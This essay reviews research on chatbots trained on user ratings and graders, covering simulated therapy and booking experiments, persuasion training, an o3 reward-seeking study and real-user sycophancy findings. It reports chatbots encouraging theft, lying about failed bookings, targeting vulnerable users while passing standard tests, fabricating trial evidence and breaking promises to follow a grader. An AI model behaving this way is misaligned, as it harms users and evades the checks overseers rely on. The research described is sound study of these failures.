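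3. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. Training makes replies like those with a thumbs-up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs-down less likely. The new version goes back to step 1.

This method can reinforce only what the chatbot tries. At first the chatbot almost never tried anything harmful, but within a few rounds it was behaving badly in all four settings.

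| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed, which users couldn't see | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of it |
| Advice | Getting undecided users to try something risky, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the risks |
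| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit considers taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever, describes the theft as a loan, and tells her how to avoid being noticed.

Williams and colleagues designed these settings to reward bad behaviour. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, users who take up smoking or gambling enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and their results don't measure how common it would be in practice. But the results show that little training is needed to override a chatbot's earlier safety training when the ratings favour harm. The same thing happened with Google's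 Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model.

Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming". They distinguish it from the deeper effect of some simulated recommenders, which learned to change what users want. The pharmacist already wanted to gamble, so the chatbot only had to approve.

### One user in fifty

Because most people would not thank a therapist for encouraging them to steal, the researchers ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read notes that described these vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

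Invented ratings show why this wins approval. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and candid advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and candid advice 7.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is candid with everyone | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 7 | 9 | **7.04** |

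A company that tracked the average would see it rise by 0.1 and probably welcome the increase. The training method could also magnify this small advantage, because it uses only the most extreme conversations. Vulnerable users are only one user in fifty, but if they gave the highest ratings of all, they could supply almost a third of the thumbs-up examples (2% of all conversations, out of the 6.25% selected).

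In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to target them even when the notes did not say that anyone was gullible. In one experiment, the only clue was a user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage harm among people who liked red. In another, vulnerable and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It did so less accurately, behaving harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the rest.

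This targeting helps explain why standard tests missed the problem. The researchers gave their trained chatbots established tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and even those trained only on vulnerable users often scored about the same as before training. The one trained with 2% vulnerable users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. The test questions are general and don't include the clues that trigger the harmful replies, so the chatbot behaves as it does with the other 98% of users.

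A developer would have a better chance of finding the problem in the training conversations, which do include vulnerable users. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to judge such conversations, it detected the harm in the therapy and politics settings but often missed the subtler behaviour in the other two.

### Remedies that backfired

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. In the therapy setting this barely helped, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A company that used this method and relied on those tests would conclude that its chatbot had become safer.

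The other remedy was to filter the conversations with another model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about reservations and learned to discourage people from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users may never suspect this kind of manipulation, whereas they discover a false booking when no ticket arrives.

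The filter failed because it let borderline conversations through. The ones closest to the forbidden behaviour could still earn the highest ratings, so the chatbot kept learning from them.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason privately before replying, which it had not done in training, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but they caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

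### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave models tasks in which bad conduct was not the only way to win. The models were told to stick to the facts as they wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The model was then trained on the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

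The researchers measured success by pitting each trained model against its untrained self, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, looked for misconduct. These are the results for text feedback:

| Misconduct | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: share of texts, before → after | Llama: win rate | Llama: share of texts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
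| Election disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation about news | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Some of the changes are small but matter. One product description didn't mention what a watch case was made of, and the trained model wrote that it was silicone. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote in its post that 80 people died.

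The paper's abstract pairs sales and election gains with harms measured in different trained models. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the method that produced the sales increase raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The "increase in sales" means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points more than chance. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism, although Qwen gained only 2.4 points in that run. Only the social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single trained model.

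The percentages also make some small changes look large. A 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand. The judge examined the pitches three times, and in two runs it flagged the same share before and after training. The whole increase comes from the third run, so it could easily be noise. The evidence for a rise in Qwen's news disinformation is much stronger. The number of posts flagged rose from 17 to about 49 out of 1,024, and results were similar across the three runs.

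Success did not always require deception, since Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by 29%. When El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described by age, income and education instead of life stories, the trained models again won more often, but misconduct rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18. Populism and misrepresentation rose in every case with both audiences, while disinformation and unsafe encouragement depended much more on the audience. Counting populism as misconduct is also debatable, as El and Zou partly acknowledge by noting that it can express real public feeling.

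The judge itself was reasonably reliable. Human checkers agreed with it on 88 of 100 examples, though it did worst at recognising unsafe encouragement.

### Fabricated evidence in simulated trials

Fabrication is easier to detect when the full list of facts is known. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror who at first put the probability of conviction at only 0.1. The prosecutor had three turns to speak, and its reward depended almost entirely on how far it raised that probability.

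Training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86, while invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

When the researchers asked the prosecutor whether its invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of them as real evidence than earlier versions did, so it was not always lying in the ordinary sense. Training it to recognise fabrications brought its accuracy close to perfect but hardly changed its conduct in court.

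Telling the model which methods were forbidden, or first training it on honest examples, helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Subtracting points for each forbidden method worked better and cut the use of these methods by 57% in one model. But that model became only 27% more persuasive, compared with about 75% when nothing was forbidden. The real reduction in forbidden methods may also be smaller than 57%, because the same AI judge set the penalties and measured the results.

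### Tests with real people

Simulated audiences can behave very differently from real ones. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users became highly sycophantic from their first reply to a chatbot, while human users became only slightly more sycophantic over the conversation. The two groups also differed in how their behaviour affected the chatbot's, so simulated conversations may become less realistic the longer they last. Sycophantic simulated users may also rate chatbots too generously, which would make bad conduct look more rewarding than it is.

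Some of the results carry over to people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated result. But they were judging descriptions, not using the product. A customer who receives a plastic watch case after reading that it was silicone may leave a bad review, and training on such reviews would penalize the model for the false claim.

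Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, provide much stronger evidence that persuasion conflicts with accuracy, drawn from real people rather than simulated audiences. In three experiments with 76,977 people, they tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

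A test on real users of Meta's chatbot had a milder outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot partly using a model that predicted which replies would get a heart emoji. They chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to return the following week. The version trained most strongly for hearts got 28% more of them, although users had given hearts to only about one message in a thousand. Its helpfulness score, given by a model trained on experts' judgements, fell by 16%.

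People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. These changes might irritate Ana, but they are much less serious than encouraging her to steal.

The difference may be partly because Meta kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety throughout, while the chatbot in the simulated therapy sessions was usually rewarded only for its ratings. But Han and colleagues reported averages and did not check whether the chatbot treated a small group of users worse. The largest increases in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship, where such users would be most likely to be found.

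### A grader instead of an audience

Companies also train models on rewards that don't depend on popularity. For example, when a model writes a program, an automatic grader can run tests to check that it works. Flattery can't improve this grade as it can a person's approval, but the grade is still a proxy for what users and developers want, and a model may learn to pursue the grade itself.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made models believe that the two had come apart:

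1. A language model writes thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. They describe a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

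The difference between the two copies is the grader gap:

grader gap = how often the model does X when the grader wants X − how often it does X when the grader wants the opposite

The researchers used documents to convey the grader's preference rather than stating it in the instructions, because models may recognise such an instruction as a test and give the answer they think the testers want. The documents also had to cover users' preferences, because a model that had learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and do it for their sake.

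Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from successive stages of one training run. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the job only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Grader gap |
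|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, even though the leadership wanted the opposite. It had been breaking the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. It became much more honest only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model came under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, produced the same pattern.

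The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, against the leadership and against an invented European law, though the increase was uncertain on some sets. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, the gap changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing what the documents contained.

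Højmark and colleagues suggest that models learn to follow the grader because doing so is rewarded in almost every training task. Suppose one task rewards short programs, another rewards fast ones, and a third rewards detailed comments. Working out what the grader rewards helps with all three, so training reinforces that habit more often than a habit of writing short programs, which helps only with the first. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes this habit in a late version of o3, which was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after noticing a stray line about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

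The explanation is plausible but unproved, since nobody repeated o3's training with a different reward to see whether the gap still grew. There is some support from two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average grader gap on one of the style choices rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

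This study avoids some weaknesses of the experiments with simulated audiences. OpenAI trained o3 as a commercial model, not to produce misconduct for an experiment. The record also shows whether o3 used the forbidden tool, so less depends on an AI judge's opinion. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the versions tested had no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. Training on fake documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways.

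Rewarding honesty would be an obvious remedy, and the late version's drop to 9% suggests that it would work when the model predicts that a grader will check. An ordinary honesty test could not show what the model would do at other times, because the model might also predict grading during the test.

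## Chatbot conversations that users rate well and that weaken their judgement

Experiments with simulated users show that training a chatbot on users' approval can make it behave worse, but they don't show how often real conversations go wrong or how those conversations affect people. Since 2025, several studies have looked at real users, mostly people seeking personal advice. Flattery can do more harm in personal advice than in an answer about a recipe.

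Ana never asked her feed for the airport quarrel, and when it appeared she could see that a stranger had posted it. Now suppose she cancels on her sister an hour before a birthday dinner, feels bad, and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. The chatbot answers with its own judgement, based only on her side of the story. Because she asked for it, this influence is more open than a feed's, and she can weigh the reasons before accepting them. But she wanted a second opinion, and if the chatbot would have backed her whatever she had done, it has only repeated her own opinion without her knowing.

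### How often Claude flatters people who want advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people wanted guidance on their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

A Claude model graded these guidance conversations for sycophancy, checking for instance whether Claude kept to its view when challenged. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In one common failure, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

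Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Some of that difference may reflect the kinds of conversation in which people argue, but it also suggests that users can get a more flattering answer just by objecting to a candid one.

Anthropic used such exchanges to write training scenarios for its next models. When giving relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in a deliberately hard test, which involved continuing conversations where earlier versions had already flattered the user. Many other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't say how much the new training contributed. As with GPT-5, the training and the test may also have relied on the same grader and so missed the same kinds of sycophancy.

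### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm to users' judgement in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

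The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't really rank them that way. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest but be too busy to write a public comment, and the chatbot might draft one that misstates her position.

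The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study and compares users' ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the chatbot may distort | A severe case | How common severe cases were | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs of actual harm |
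|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to it | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them could severely distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software.

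The low rates also make the estimates sensitive to classifier errors. At 1 in 1,300, the sample contains about 1,140 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. If the classifier wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. An initial screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

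Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often, it validated what users already believed, at their request. When some users described being watched or stalked, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others had it write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some who sent these messages regretted it immediately, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

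The thumbs-up rates come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate. Potentially harmful conversations had higher approval in every subject, so the difference isn't just due to people rating relationship advice more kindly than faulty code.

The lower approval after people acted is weaker evidence than it looks. Each conversation has one rating, so the study compares different conversations, not the same person's opinion before and after acting. The classifier also identified misguided actions partly by the user's regret, and that regret almost guarantees a low rating. The ratings after acting also leave out anyone who sent a message Claude wrote and never came back to complain.

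The result for beliefs is more troubling. People who showed signs of having adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, and most of those the researchers identified in the December sample kept believing it. Like Bob, the imagined convert to conspiracy theories, they might still approve if asked much later.

Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would therefore reward some of the conversations most likely to mislead people, a risk OpenAI took with its April 2025 update. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, that had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of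 disempowering answers much.

### Experiments with flattering advice

Transcripts don't show what someone would have done with different advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. These are the effects of endorsement compared with criticism:

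| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship included apologising or changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

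Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the chatbot 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

The drop in the live chat is about half a point on a seven-point scale. No outsider judged those real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The chatbot's endorsement could not help them find out, because it would have endorsed them whether or not they were at fault.

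A bigger limitation is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the difference in people's willingness to apologise may have come from endorsement reducing it or criticism increasing it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. That test didn't measure willingness to apologise, and Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Still, criticism probably accounts for some of the effect in the earlier experiments.

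Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had a conversation every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used none. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot, although they spent just as much time with others. The difference is small, about 0.2 SD. The researchers attribute part of it to people comparing the chatbot with the people in their lives, since they felt almost as well understood by it. Friends and family who sometimes disagree with them may seem less satisfying by comparison.

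### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment on loneliness and dependence. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

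In the revised version of the paper, these assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. The first version had reported slightly better results for the voices, after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT. That adjustment weakens the randomised comparison, because the voices changed how long people used it. People assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people assigned text.

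Participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting levels. This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and therefore talk to ChatGPT more.

The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all helped or harmed people. Average use was barely above the required five minutes, so we can also learn little from it about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion analysis of over 3 million conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

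### Reliance and dependence

Much of this evidence could simply describe people getting what they asked for. People defer to doctors and lawyers without losing their autonomy, and Ana might decide on reflection that a chatbot handles awkward emails better than she does. If she endorses her reliance on it, she passes the test of second-order desires. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't disempowering in itself, and they argue that the same is true of losing a skill such as navigating by the stars once GPS is available. Anthropic stresses that Claude didn't push people towards giving up their agency, and that they were "voluntarily ceding it". Some told Claude that they couldn't get or afford professional help.

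This is a good defence when people know what they are relying on. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to go on talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, which are reasonable things to want. But the chatbots had no labels, so participants didn't know that one was designed to agree. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "honest". Choosing comfort is an exercise of autonomy only when people don't mistake it for an impartial opinion. Repeating the experiment with labels would show how many people still wanted the chatbot that agrees.

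Hours of use and ratings can't be used to tell healthy reliance from dependence. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot about 20 yes-or-no decisions, and its advice to each is right 14 times. Both are pleased and give it a thumbs-up. Ana follows 13 of the right suggestions and rejects five of the six wrong ones, so she decides correctly 18 times. Ben follows every suggestion and decides correctly 14 times.

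Ana is clearly using her own judgement. Ben isn't, but he may not be dependent on the chatbot. If he would have got only ten decisions right by himself, following it every time is sensible.

To find out whether the chatbot has weakened Ben's judgement, researchers would have to test people like him without it. They could randomly assign people to make decisions with or without a chatbot for several months, then give both groups new decisions to make alone. If the chatbot group now got seven right while the other group still got ten, using the chatbot would have weakened their judgement. That loss matters more than forgetting how to navigate by the stars, because Ben needs his judgement to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

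Dependence can also mean being unable to stop. Sharma and colleagues used a scale that ranged from functioning normally without the chatbot to being unable to get through the day without it. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed signs of severe dependence, but a transcript contains only what people choose to mention. As with feeds, offering users a binding time limit would reveal more, because those who accepted it would show that they doubted they could cut down alone.

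Companies could also ask people about the advice again a month later. Anthropic has proposed follow-up interviews to learn what happens after people receive guidance. Asking everyone, including those who never returned to the conversation, would also capture regrets that people didn't come back to report. For a quarrel like Ana's, the interviewer could ask whether she and her sister are speaking again.
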